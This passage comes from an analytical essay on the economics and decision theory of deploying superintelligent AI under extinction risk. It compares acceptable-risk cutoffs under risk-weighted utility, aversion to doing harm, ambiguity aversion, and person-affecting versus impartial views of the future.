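Shulman objected to the earlier model, but the later model's main results still assume a single planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or reverse those results, but reply that slowing technology would lower the total danger only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman's examples make such a failure quite plausible for AI. The simpler argument about time spent in danger doesn't depend on a wise planner, but without one it gives no reason to expect that a safe stage will ever come.

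### Several catastrophes at once

People facing several dangers can't consider each one separately when deciding which to prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows this with an example in which γ is 2 and two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. If both happen, consumption falls to a quarter. People can prevent either one by giving up a fraction of their consumption both now and at that date.

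If people faced only one catastrophe, they would give up as much as 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If they faced two, they would give up as much as 40% to prevent either one, because the threat of the other makes them expect to be poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% they would give up for the two separately.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, because preventing either catastrophe is worth 40%. But people should prevent only one, since welfare is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both. Once they have prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs.

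The same thing can happen with many small catastrophes. In another example with γ = 2, preventing each catastrophe is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. People should prevent only 17 of them, however many there are. With γ = 3, they should prevent only nine. Preventing the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake, because it may cost so much that people would do better to prevent two smaller ones instead.

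An AI that protected people from several dangers would be attractive because they would pay for it only once. In the two-catastrophe example, a technology that prevented both for a single payment of 35% would raise welfare to −3.08. But superintelligence carries a risk of extinction, and Martin and Pindyck consider catastrophes that make people poorer rather than kill them all.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, the second danger makes preventing the first more valuable, but a second extinction risk makes preventing the first less valuable, because the people saved may die anyway. For instance, if humanity faced two independent 50% risks of extinction, removing one would raise its chance of survival from 25% to 50%. If it faced only one, removing it would raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

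How much AI would lower these risks also depends on what other precautions people take. If vaccines, arms control and better monitoring could lower the illustrative b from 8% to 4% without superintelligence, and AI would still lower it to 0.8%, the survival-only cutoff would fall from 7.3% to 3.2%. An evaluator should compare AI with a world where governments take other sensible precautions, provided they really would.

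### How large are the other dangers?

The illustrative 8% a century is higher than most of the available estimates. Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes add almost nothing to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the history of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to estimate the natural extinction hazard. They put it below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than about 0.012% a century.

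Estimates for human-made dangers are much less certain. According to a commenter on leopold's post, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 19% in *The Precipice* (2020), with about half of that from AI. The commenter removed AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, and estimated that 0.3% to 4% would remain if growth stopped. This is a rough adjustment to one philosopher's judgment, and an existential catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone.

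The simulation's yearly hazard of 0.1%, or about 9.5% a century, matches a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern assumed that figure for discounting the future and did not measure the danger. Trammell's example of 1% a century is about a tenth as large.

In the more recent Metaculus forecasts that Growiec and Prettner cite, the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about 3 percentage points due to AI and about 2 due to everything else.

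The following table assumes, for illustration, that successful AI would remove nine-tenths of each risk.

| Estimate of danger from other causes | b | Survival-only cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | Below 0.012% a century | About 0.01% at most |
| Trammell's example for today's hazard | 1% a century | 0.9% |
| Metaculus users | About 2% by 2100 | 1.8% |
| Ord's estimates, adjusted for an end to growth | 0.3% to 4% a century | 0.3% to 3.6% |
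| Stern's assumption | 9.5% a century | 8.7% |

Most of these cutoffs are below the 5% median estimate of AI risk in the 2023 survey of researchers. If the Metaculus users are right about other dangers, even an AI that removed all of them would justify accepting no more than a 2% risk. Their estimate for AI is 3 percentage points, which accounts for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI by 2100, so the risk from deploying one should be higher. For people who accept these numbers, protection from other catastrophes is a benefit of AI but not enough to justify deploying it without a further reason, such as longer lives.

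### Would AI make them smaller?

AI could also raise the other risks. Suppose that half of the 8% comes from engineered pandemics and half from war and other causes. If AI cut the risk from war and other causes by 90% but doubled the risk from pandemics, b′ would be 8.4%. Deploying the AI would then lower the chance of survival even if the AI posed no direct risk.

Aschenbrenner himself has warned of something similar. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, he wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that he expected the main threat from superintelligence to be cheap and widespread access to new weapons of mass destruction, rather than AI that nobody can control. An evaluator can count deaths from such weapons in either a or b′, but not both. Surveys that ask about extinction caused by AI may already include these deaths.

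AI may increase the danger of pandemics before it improves protection against them. It can help people design both medicines and pathogens, but a medicine must pass clinical trials and reach billions of people, while a terrorist could release a pathogen without waiting for approval. Other protections, such as wastewater monitoring and better air filters, don't need clinical trials, so AI might help most by making these cheaper.

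In computer security, an AI that finds a flaw in a program can help its owner fix it or an attacker exploit it. The net effect on security depends partly on how quickly owners install fixes. A cyberattack is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, but it could lead to a greater danger, as in Jones's example of a person who uses AI to hack a virology laboratory.

AI could lower the risk of war if it helped governments verify treaties or avoid false alarms, but competition to build it could raise that risk. Faster, please! reports that Aschenbrenner expects the first country with superintelligence to have a potentially decisive military advantage, and considers an international race extremely dangerous. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. A government that expected to fall permanently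 behind might attack before its rival built superintelligence.

The weaker AI that people already have poses dangers whether or not superintelligence is built, so those dangers belong in b. Suppose weaker AI raised b from 2% to 4% by making biological weapons easier to build, and superintelligence could remove nine-tenths of the risk in either case. The survival-only cutoff for superintelligence would double, from 1.8% to 3.6%. Evidence that today's AI helps people build weapons is a reason to restrict today's AI, but if the restrictions fail, the same evidence can become a reason to accept more risk from a stronger system that could provide a defense.

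## Risk aversion beyond diminishing utility

Curvature makes no difference to an evaluator who cares only about humanity's survival, because the path with the better odds of survival is better at any γ. But people can be cautious for reasons other than diminishing utility. They may weight a bad outcome by more than its probability, mind causing a disaster more than failing to prevent one, or find it especially terrible for everyone to die together. These attitudes don't always favor refusing the AI, because people could also go extinct without it.

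Most of the examples below assume, as before, that other dangers cause extinction with a probability of 8% without AI and 0.8% with it. Some also assume that surviving with AI is worth twice as much as surviving without it.

### Giving the worst outcome extra weight

Under expected utility, an outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Under a rank-dependent rule, its weight also depends on how it compares with the other possible outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule of this kind called risk-weighted expected utility. The evaluator starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value is

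u₁ + w(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + w(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious person is Rhoda, for whom w(p) = p². An even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility is worth 50 to someone who maximizes expected utility but only 25 to Rhoda. Because the units are utility rather than dollars, they already account for any diminishing returns, and Rhoda's caution is additional.

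In the choice over AI, the worst outcome is extinction, with a utility of zero. Each option is then worth w(probability of survival) times the utility of surviving. Rhoda should deploy the AI if

[(1 − a)(1 − b′)]² × (utility of surviving with AI) > (1 − b)² × (utility of surviving without AI),

where b′ is the risk from other causes that remains with AI. The table gives the cutoffs for Rhoda and for some other weightings.

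| w(p) | Value of an even chance of 0 or 100 | Cutoff if AI doubles the value of surviving | Cutoff if AI only makes survival more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 50 | 54% | 7.3% |
| p² | 25 | 34% | 7.3% |
| p³ | 12.5 | 26% | 7.3% |
| p¹⁰ | 0.1 | 13% | 7.3% |

Rhoda's cutoff is 34% rather than 54% because she gives less weight to the chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If AI improves nothing except survival, her cutoff is the same as everyone else's. Under any weighting, a higher chance of survival has more weight than a lower one, so she also picks the path with the better odds. For an AI with other benefits, more extreme caution lowers the cutoff toward 7.3% but never below it.

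If the benefit is faster growth, this caution adds to the effect of diminishing utility. With w(p) = p² and no other dangers, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth falls from 35% to 19% for γ = 1.01, and from 4.9% to 2.5% for γ = 2. The effect is much smaller if the benefit is a very long life. Bostrom's cutoff for 1,400 years of life falls from 97% to 83%.

Rhoda is also cautious about benefits that might not arrive. Suppose surviving with AI is equally likely to be worth three times as much as surviving without it or just the same. On average it is still worth twice as much, so the cutoff under expected utility stays at 54%, but Rhoda's falls from 34% to 24%.

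An evaluator who fears a long future of misery more than extinction would give the extra weight to that future instead, and in an extreme case might prefer extinction to risking such a future.

### Refusing to learn more

The usual argument for rank-dependent rules rests on a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

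No assignment of utilities makes both choices consistent with expected utility theory, because in each case people are deciding whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory. Rhoda would make both usual choices if $5 million had between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

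People are attracted to the million partly because it is certain, but neither path offers certain survival. Allais's example is therefore weaker evidence for caution about AI than for caution about money. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, also question whether Buchak's rule explains the example. They argue that the rule applies only when people consider outcomes in full, in what they call the "grand world", and that it does not easily produce the usual choices there. In the grand world, a million dollars is no longer a certain outcome, because the recipient's life could still go well or badly.

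The main objection to such rules is that they can lead people to reject a plan that is better however things turn out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is technically possible. If it is, launching it would have a 20% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise double the value of the future. Assume for simplicity that there are no other dangers and that an ordinary future is worth 1.

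Before anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible, Rhoda compares two policies. Never launching is worth 1. Launching superintelligence if it proves possible leads to extinction with probability 4%, an ordinary future with probability 80% and a doubled future with probability 16%. Rhoda values this policy at 0.96² + 0.16², or about 0.947, so she prefers never launching. But if research then shows that superintelligence is possible, she values launching at 0.8² × 2, or 1.28, and wants to launch. Someone who maximized expected utility would favor launching both before and after the research.

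Now suppose the research would also produce a small medical benefit, worth 0.01 whatever it revealed about superintelligence. If Rhoda foresees that she would change her mind, she will refuse to fund the research, because funding it would lead to the policy she dislikes, worth only about 0.957 even with the medical benefit. Yet she could have had 1.01 by funding the research and then not launching. The philosopher Rachael Briggs considers it irrational to give up a plan that is certain to turn out better than the one Rhoda chooses.

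Buchak agrees that nobody should reject a better available plan, and offers two ways for Rhoda to avoid doing so. The first treats a person as a series of selves who each make their own decisions. Rhoda today cannot choose for Rhoda tomorrow any more than she can choose for a stranger, so doing the research without launching was never one of her options. The second treats her as a single agent who lasts over time. She should then choose the best plan at the start and keep to it, even if she later prefers to launch.

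For a decision about AI, the later selves would probably be different people. A government that decides today not to build superintelligence cannot be sure that its successors will keep to that decision once they learn that it is possible. Binding them to the plan would require something like a treaty that is hard to leave. Without one, a cautious government might have reason to oppose even useful research. Buchak defends Rhoda's rationality, but her replies don't solve this problem.

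Richard Pettigrew, a critic like Briggs, objects that Rhoda's valuations are inaccurate. If one bet pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays the reverse, Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors of her two valuations total 6,250, compared with 5,000 if she had valued each bet at 50. Buchak replies that an option's value is a guide to choosing rather than a prediction of what it will pay, and that Rhoda cares more about errors when the result is bad.

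Even if this kind of caution is reasonable in a person's own affairs, it may not be when they act for others. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion of Buchak's kind is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic. The argument is about whether to give to one charity or several, but it would also apply to a planner who wanted only what was best for humanity. A planner who had to respect the attitudes of the people at risk might still need to use a cautious weighting, because they would be imposing the danger on cautious people.

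### Aversion to making things worse

Many people would feel worse about launching an AI that killed everyone than about failing to launch one that would have saved them. Suppose that deploying AI would reduce the total risk of extinction from 8% to 6%, and that the causes of extinction on the two paths are independent. There are then four possibilities:

| | People would survive without AI | People would go extinct without AI |
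|---|---|---|
| People survive with AI | 86.5% | 7.5% |
| People go extinct with AI | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Deploying the AI saves a doomed world with probability 7.5% and dooms a world that would have survived with probability 5.5%. An evaluator who gives the two equal weight deploys it, but one who gives the harm 1.5 times as much weight compares 7.5% with 8.3% (1.5 × 5.5%) and refuses, even though extinction is more likely without the AI.

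Now suppose a company will deploy the AI unless someone stops it. For the same evaluator, pausing is the action that might do harm. It has a 7.5% chance of dooming a world that AI would have saved, which the evaluator counts as 11.3%, and a 5.5% chance of preventing a disaster, so the evaluator refuses to pause. With these figures, they would stick with whatever was going to happen anyway as long as the total extinction risk with AI was between 5.5% and 11.5%. They would even let a company deploy an AI that raised the total risk from 8% to 11%.

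In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this kind of attitude difference-making risk aversion. The person is averse to risk in how much better or worse they make the world, rather than in how good the world is. Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude is incompatible with pure benevolence, the desire that the world be as good as possible, because it violates stochastic dominance.

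One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. Here, deploying the AI gives a 94% chance of survival and refusing gives 92%. If survival is equally good either way, deployment dominates, yet the evaluator who gives harm extra weight refuses to deploy.

The conflict can arise even when neither option could do harm. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, a coin toss will leave the world at a goodness of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One option adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option gives the world the same chances, but its higher result is slightly better. Someone averse to risk in their own contribution may still prefer to add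 10 for certain.

A person deciding about their own life would find this strange. A treatment that cut a patient's risk of dying from 8% to 6% would be worth having, even though it would kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. In the AI example, everyone in the world is in the patient's position.

The evaluator's choice also depends on how the risk of extinction with AI is related to the risk without it. Suppose AI would cause extinction only in cases where humanity would have died out anyway. Deploying it would then have a 2% chance of preventing extinction and no chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The evaluator would deploy it, although the risks are still 8% without AI and 6% with it. Nobody can observe both futures, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn which assumption about the relationship is right.

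It may also be unclear what the default is. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people can identify what doing nothing means, but note that the whole approach fails if they cannot. For a company that has built a dangerous AI, doing nothing means leaving it switched off, while for a government that could stop the company, it means allowing the launch. In the 6% example, a company with this attitude would not launch the AI, but a government with the same attitude would not stop another company from launching it.

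*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs to such theories. One is to match outcomes by rank rather than by which future they occur in, comparing the worst result of one option with the worst of the other, and so on. By this method, deploying the AI counts as saving the world with probability 2% and dooming it with probability zero. Another is to treat each option in turn as the default, rather than always inaction. For the evaluator above, deploying then scores −0.8 points when refusal is the default, and refusing scores −5.8 points when deployment is the default. With either change, the evaluator would deploy, because the feature that made it cautious is gone.

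This kind of risk aversion can also make groups do worse than they need to. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will save four lives. Each prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives without the harm. Something similar could happen with AI safety if exactly one of two difficult approaches would work and every funder preferred a modest but reliable contribution.

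Greaves and colleagues leave open that it is sometimes acceptable to give harm extra weight, since morality may involve more than benevolence. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, and they could refuse to launch the AI for that reason. But this is a view about responsibility, and it wouldn't make refusal the safer choice for the people whose lives are at stake.

### A 10% chance of extinction or the deaths of one in ten

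Jones's planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies to be as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Both cause 800 million deaths on average in a population of 8 billion, but many people instinctively feel that the first is much worse.

One explanation for this instinct is evolutionary. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, by the economists Robson and Samuelson (2019), sets out an argument Robson had made earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a population has an even chance of leaving one or three offspring. If their luck is independent, they leave two on average, and a large population doubles every generation. If they share the same luck, the population stays the same size in about half the generations and triples in the rest, so in the long run it grows by an average factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation.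 After 20 generations, independent luck has multiplied the population by about a million, and shared luck typically by about 59,000. Natural selection should therefore make people more averse to shared risks than to independent ones.

The difference is greatest when the bad outcome is death. If a random 1% of the population died childless in each generation, the population would grow slightly more slowly. But if there were a 1% chance in each generation that everyone died childless, the population would eventually die out.

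Robson and Samuelson also explain why shared risk is not always a disadvantage. The economists Robatto and Szentes studied populations that grow continuously and found that shared luck has no long-run effect if it changes the growth rate. A population that grows at 2% and 4% in alternate years ends up the same size as one that grows at 3% every year. The results differ because the comparison is with a steady average growth rate rather than a steady average number of offspring.

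Robson and Samuelson then add ages to the model and find that rare shared changes in death rates can even make a population grow faster than a constant average death rate would. But these results apply to good and bad periods that the population survives, and no later growth could make up for extinction.

The evolutionary argument does more to explain the instinct than to justify it, because natural selection favors whatever spreads genes, and people may have good reasons to want something else.

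*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a more direct reason to treat individual death and extinction differently. People who care about their descendants can partly protect what they value against their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

In their model, a selfish person discounts the future at m + h, where m is the ordinary death rate and h is the yearly chance of extinction. Only the sum matters to that person, so Jones is right to treat the two risks as equivalent in this case. A family that values all its members equally discounts the future at m + h minus its birth rate, which equals h if births exactly replace deaths.

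With an illustrative m of 1% and h of 0.1%, the selfish person can expect to live another 91 years and the family can expect to last 1,000 years. The table shows what happens if either danger rises by 0.1 percentage points.

| | Selfish person | Family whose births replace its deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Present dangers | 91 years | 1,000 years |
| Ordinary death rate rises by 0.1 points | 83 years | 1,000 years |
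| Extinction hazard rises by 0.1 points | 83 years | 500 years |

The birth of a child does not compensate the person who dies or anyone who loved them. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version of the model, in which births only partly replace deaths because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. But if people care about anyone who will outlive them, extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

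The "paradox" in their title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely may have less reason to reduce the danger. If h is 0.2%, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points extends the family's expected future from 500 years to 1,000. If h is 1%, the same reduction extends it only from 100 years to 111. The family has less future to protect in the second case because the remaining danger will probably kill it off soon.

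It is less obvious how to include this aversion in a cutoff. Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest that extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate. But in their model, a higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk when γ is 1.5, so the extra weight can have the opposite of its intended effect.

Adding an extra loss for extinction avoids this problem. The next table uses the earlier example, in which AI doubles the value of surviving and reduces other risks from 8% to 0.8%.

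| How bad extinction is, compared with everyone dying separately | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 54% |
| Twice as bad | 38% |
| 10 times as bad | 16% |
| 100 times as bad | 8.2% |

The cutoff stays above 7.3% however bad extinction is, because refusing the AI also carries a risk of extinction. An evaluator strongly averse to everyone dying together should care almost entirely about which path makes that less likely. If other dangers were negligible, the cutoff would approach zero. The size of the baseline risk therefore matters more to someone with this aversion.

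Very large benefits can still justify high risks. If extinction counted as 10 times as bad as everyone dying separately, Bostrom's cutoff for 1,400 years of life would fall from 97% to 77%. Extinction would have to count as 100 times as bad to lower the cutoff to 25%.

In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that aversion to deaths that occur together can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe. A planner could instead give each an independent 50% chance of dying. The average number of deaths is one in both cases, and sharing the risk seems fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. A planner who considered only the number of deaths, and was especially averse to two at once, would have to let the first person die.

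The choice about AI involves a similar conflict. Without AI, most deaths fall on people who are old or ill. If AI could prevent many of these deaths at some risk of extinction, deploying it would replace a very unequal danger with one that everybody shares. Concern for equal risk then favors deploying AI, while aversion to catastrophe favors refusing. In Keeney's example, the planner could satisfy both by drawing lots so that exactly one person died, but no lottery could limit the deaths from an AI catastrophe to a random fraction of the population.

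### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations treat *a* and *b* as known numbers, which they are not. Many people dislike gambles with unknown probabilities, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. For example, they would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They often prefer the 50-50 urn when betting on black too, so they can't simply believe that the unknown urn has fewer red balls.

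One way to represent this attitude is to calculate an option's best and worst expected results across all the probabilities that seem possible, and to give the worst more than half the weight. In the illustrative table below, the worst result has three-quarters of the weight, only survival matters, and AI removes nine-tenths of the other risks. The middle estimates are about 7.3% for *a* and 8% for *b*, so someone who didn't mind ambiguity would be almost indifferent.

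| What is uncertain | Chance of survival with AI | Chance of survival without AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI risk (*a* from 2% to 12.6%) | 86.7% to 97.2% | 92% | Refuse |
| Only other dangers (b from 2% to 14%) | 91.4% to 92.5% | 86% to 98% | Deploy |
| Both | 86.2% to 97.8% | 86% to 98% | Almost indifferent |

Ambiguity aversion favors the path whose dangers people understand better, which at present is probably the path without AI. The individual estimates of AI risk that Growiec and Prettner reproduce vary much more widely than the estimates for other dangers. But a few extreme opinions account for much of the spread, and an evaluator who ignored them could find the two paths about equally uncertain. Greaves and colleagues describe the baseline risk of extinction as already "extremely ambiguous", and see no particular reason to expect that efforts to reduce it would make the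 total more ambiguous rather than less.

As with risk, people may instead be averse to ambiguity in the difference they make. Doing nothing is certain to make no difference, so this attitude again favors the default, whatever it is. For someone averse to ambiguity about survival itself, better evidence could change the decision without changing the middle estimate. If researchers established that *a* was very close to 7.3% while *b* remained uncertain, a person who had been almost indifferent would choose to deploy.

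## Existing people or all future people

Two evaluators who agree on every probability and dislike risk equally can still disagree about AI if one counts only existing people and the other counts all future people too. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everybody. On a person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it kills about 1% more of the people now alive. Parfit thought it many times worse, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from the survivors.

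If AI killed everyone today, 8 billion people would lose an average of 40 years each, or 320 billion years of life in total. On a person-affecting view, that is the whole loss. On the impartial view, the loss also includes the lives of people who would have been born later. If humanity would otherwise have continued at its present size, the total is 25 times as large if it would have lasted another thousand years, and 25,000 times as large if it would have lasted a million.

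This often makes the impartial view the more cautious one. But AI could also make future generations safer or more numerous, and an impartial evaluator has to count those benefits.

### One percentage point or ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

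Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. For a utilitarian, he writes, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". If the future would last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10 million years.

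On a person-affecting view, the answer depends on whether people now alive could live to see such a future. If they could not, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a loss Bostrom puts on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease. If they could, perhaps because medicine had stopped aging, they would lose far more from extinction, but also far more from dying of old age before the technology arrived, so they would need both human survival and fast progress. Bostrom thinks it unwarranted to put the probability that they could live that long below about 1%.

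Bostrom's 2026 paper covers only existing people. In a preface, he writes that the impartial analysis he had also planned "might never get done". Häggström finds the omission very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future has great moral importance.

The figure of 10 million years counts only lost time, not the chance that something else kills everyone during the delay. If the natural extinction risk were at its estimated upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, a delay of about 8,700 years would add one percentage point of extinction risk. If all other dangers came to 1% a century, a delay of one century would add as much. An impartial evaluator should therefore minimize the total risk of extinction, which could mean either refusing AI or deploying it.

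The argument also assumes that nothing valuable would follow humanity. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the impartial argument for delay and questions whether utilitarians should accept it. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AIs that replaced people. If those AIs had good lives, a utilitarian who counted them would consider human extinction a much smaller loss. If they had no experiences, the loss would be as large as Bostrom assumes.

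### When longer lives mean more people

In Jones's model, concern for the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for a singularity, which makes consumption infinite immediately. Jones sets the discounting part of the combined rate r at 1% a year in the usual case and lowers it to −0.45%, after the allowance for births, in the other.

| γ | Usual discounting, same death rate | Usual discounting, death rate halved | Little discounting, same death rate | Little discounting, death rate halved |
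|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

If AI doesn't change the death rate, more concern for the future lowers the cutoff. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% because later generations, who would be rich even without AI, count for more. The cutoff approaches zero as r does.

If AI halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. One set of figures that fits Jones's assumptions is a discount rate of 0.55% and birth and death rates of 1% each. Without AI, the population stays constant and r is 0.55%. With AI, the death rate falls to 0.5% but the birth rate stays at 1%, so the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. That growth cancels most of the discounting and leaves r at only 0.05%. With γ = 2,

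- the future without AI is worth 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255, or about 1,233
- the future with successful AI is worth 7/0.0005, or 14,000.

The cutoff is 1 − 1,233/14,000, or 91%. After a thousand years, there would be almost 150 times as many people as today, and about 61% of the value of the future with AI would come after that.

Because permanent population growth might seem to explain the result, Jones gives a second example without it. In this example, the same number of people are born every year, everyone lives equally long, and the planner doesn't discount the future. If AI doubles the length of life, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. The result therefore doesn't require the population to grow forever, though the population still has to become larger.

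That may be impossible if land, energy or other resources limit how many people can live at once. If the population could never exceed its present size, people who lived twice as long could have only half as many children. The same number of people would be alive at every date, just as well off as before, so the utilitarian total would not change. In this case, the 91% cutoff would fall back to 3.1%, and the 50% cutoff in the second example would fall to zero. If resources allowed the population to double but no more, the first cutoff would be about 42%.

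A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two equally good lives of 100 years. On a person-affecting view, longer lives for existing people are valuable even if they leave room for fewer births. The two views can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same medical breakthrough. AI might also raise the resource limit, for example by letting people live on other planets, but only to the extent that they could not have done so without AI.

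Houlden traces the high cutoffs to total utilitarianism, in which the value of additional people doesn't diminish as the population grows. In Jones's first model, where people choose how long to run the AI, each percentage point of population growth offsets a percentage point of extinction hazard. At a hazard of 2% a year, someone with γ = 2 would not use the AI at all. If the AI also made the population grow by 1% a year, they would run it for four and a half years and accept a total extinction risk of 8.6%. On a person-affecting view, births don't offset any of this risk, because they don't benefit the people who might die.

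### How long would the other dangers last?

Jones leaves out extinction from other causes. For an impartial evaluator, how long those dangers would last can matter more than how large they are.

The illustrative table uses the earlier example, in which AI cuts the risk from other causes from 8% to 0.8% a century. It assumes that AI has no other benefits and that, once the dangerous period ends, the risk falls to 0.01% a century with or without AI. Humanity would then last another 10,000 centuries on average.

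| How long the dangerous period lasts | Impartial cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 7.3% |
| 2 centuries | 14% |
| 5 centuries | 31% |
| 10 centuries | 53% |
| 50 centuries | 98% |
| Forever | 90% |

If the danger lasts only one century, the cutoff is the same as for an evaluator who cares only about surviving that century. If the danger lasts forever, humanity survives for an average of 12.5 centuries without AI (1/0.08) and 125 with it (1/0.008). An evaluator who cares only about the average would accept up to a 90% chance of immediate extinction for a future ten times as long. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cutoff is even higher, because humanity would have less than a 2% chance of reaching the safe period without AI.

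Someone who counted only the remaining years of people now alive would have a cutoff of about 2.9% in every row, because most of those people will die of ordinary causes within a century. So if AI's only benefit is protection from other catastrophes, someone who counts all future people accepts more AI risk than someone who counts only existing people.

A permanent danger also shortens the delay that Bostrom's argument would justify to reduce extinction risk. If humanity will last only 1,250 years on average, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 12.5 years rather than 10 million.

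### Is this a time of perils?

Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the idea, and Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, holds a version of it.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this idea in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk b, and the value of the future is

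v × (1 − b)/b.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because a higher risk also leaves less of a future to protect. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about extinction makes preventing it less valuable unless the danger will soon end.

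The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on how soon the risk will fall anyway. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds an expected 16 centuries of human life. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries instead, the same cut adds only 0.4 centuries.

Thorstad doubts three reasons for expecting the danger to end soon:

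- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Even a perfectly united world would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's population.
- Aschenbrenner's earlier model predicts that richer societies will buy more safety. Thorstad objects that it blames consumption for dangers that mostly come from technology, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, people could use a system for deflecting asteroids to send one toward Earth.
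- Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A nearby colony would give little protection from an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence.

The first part of the second objection is weaker against the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where the hazard depends directly on technology. The other objections are reasonable, but they show that a safe future is uncertain, not that it is very unlikely.

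That difference matters because even a small chance of a very long future can account for most of an average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that a person can avoid this conclusion only by thinking there is almost no chance that the risk will ever fall close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years.

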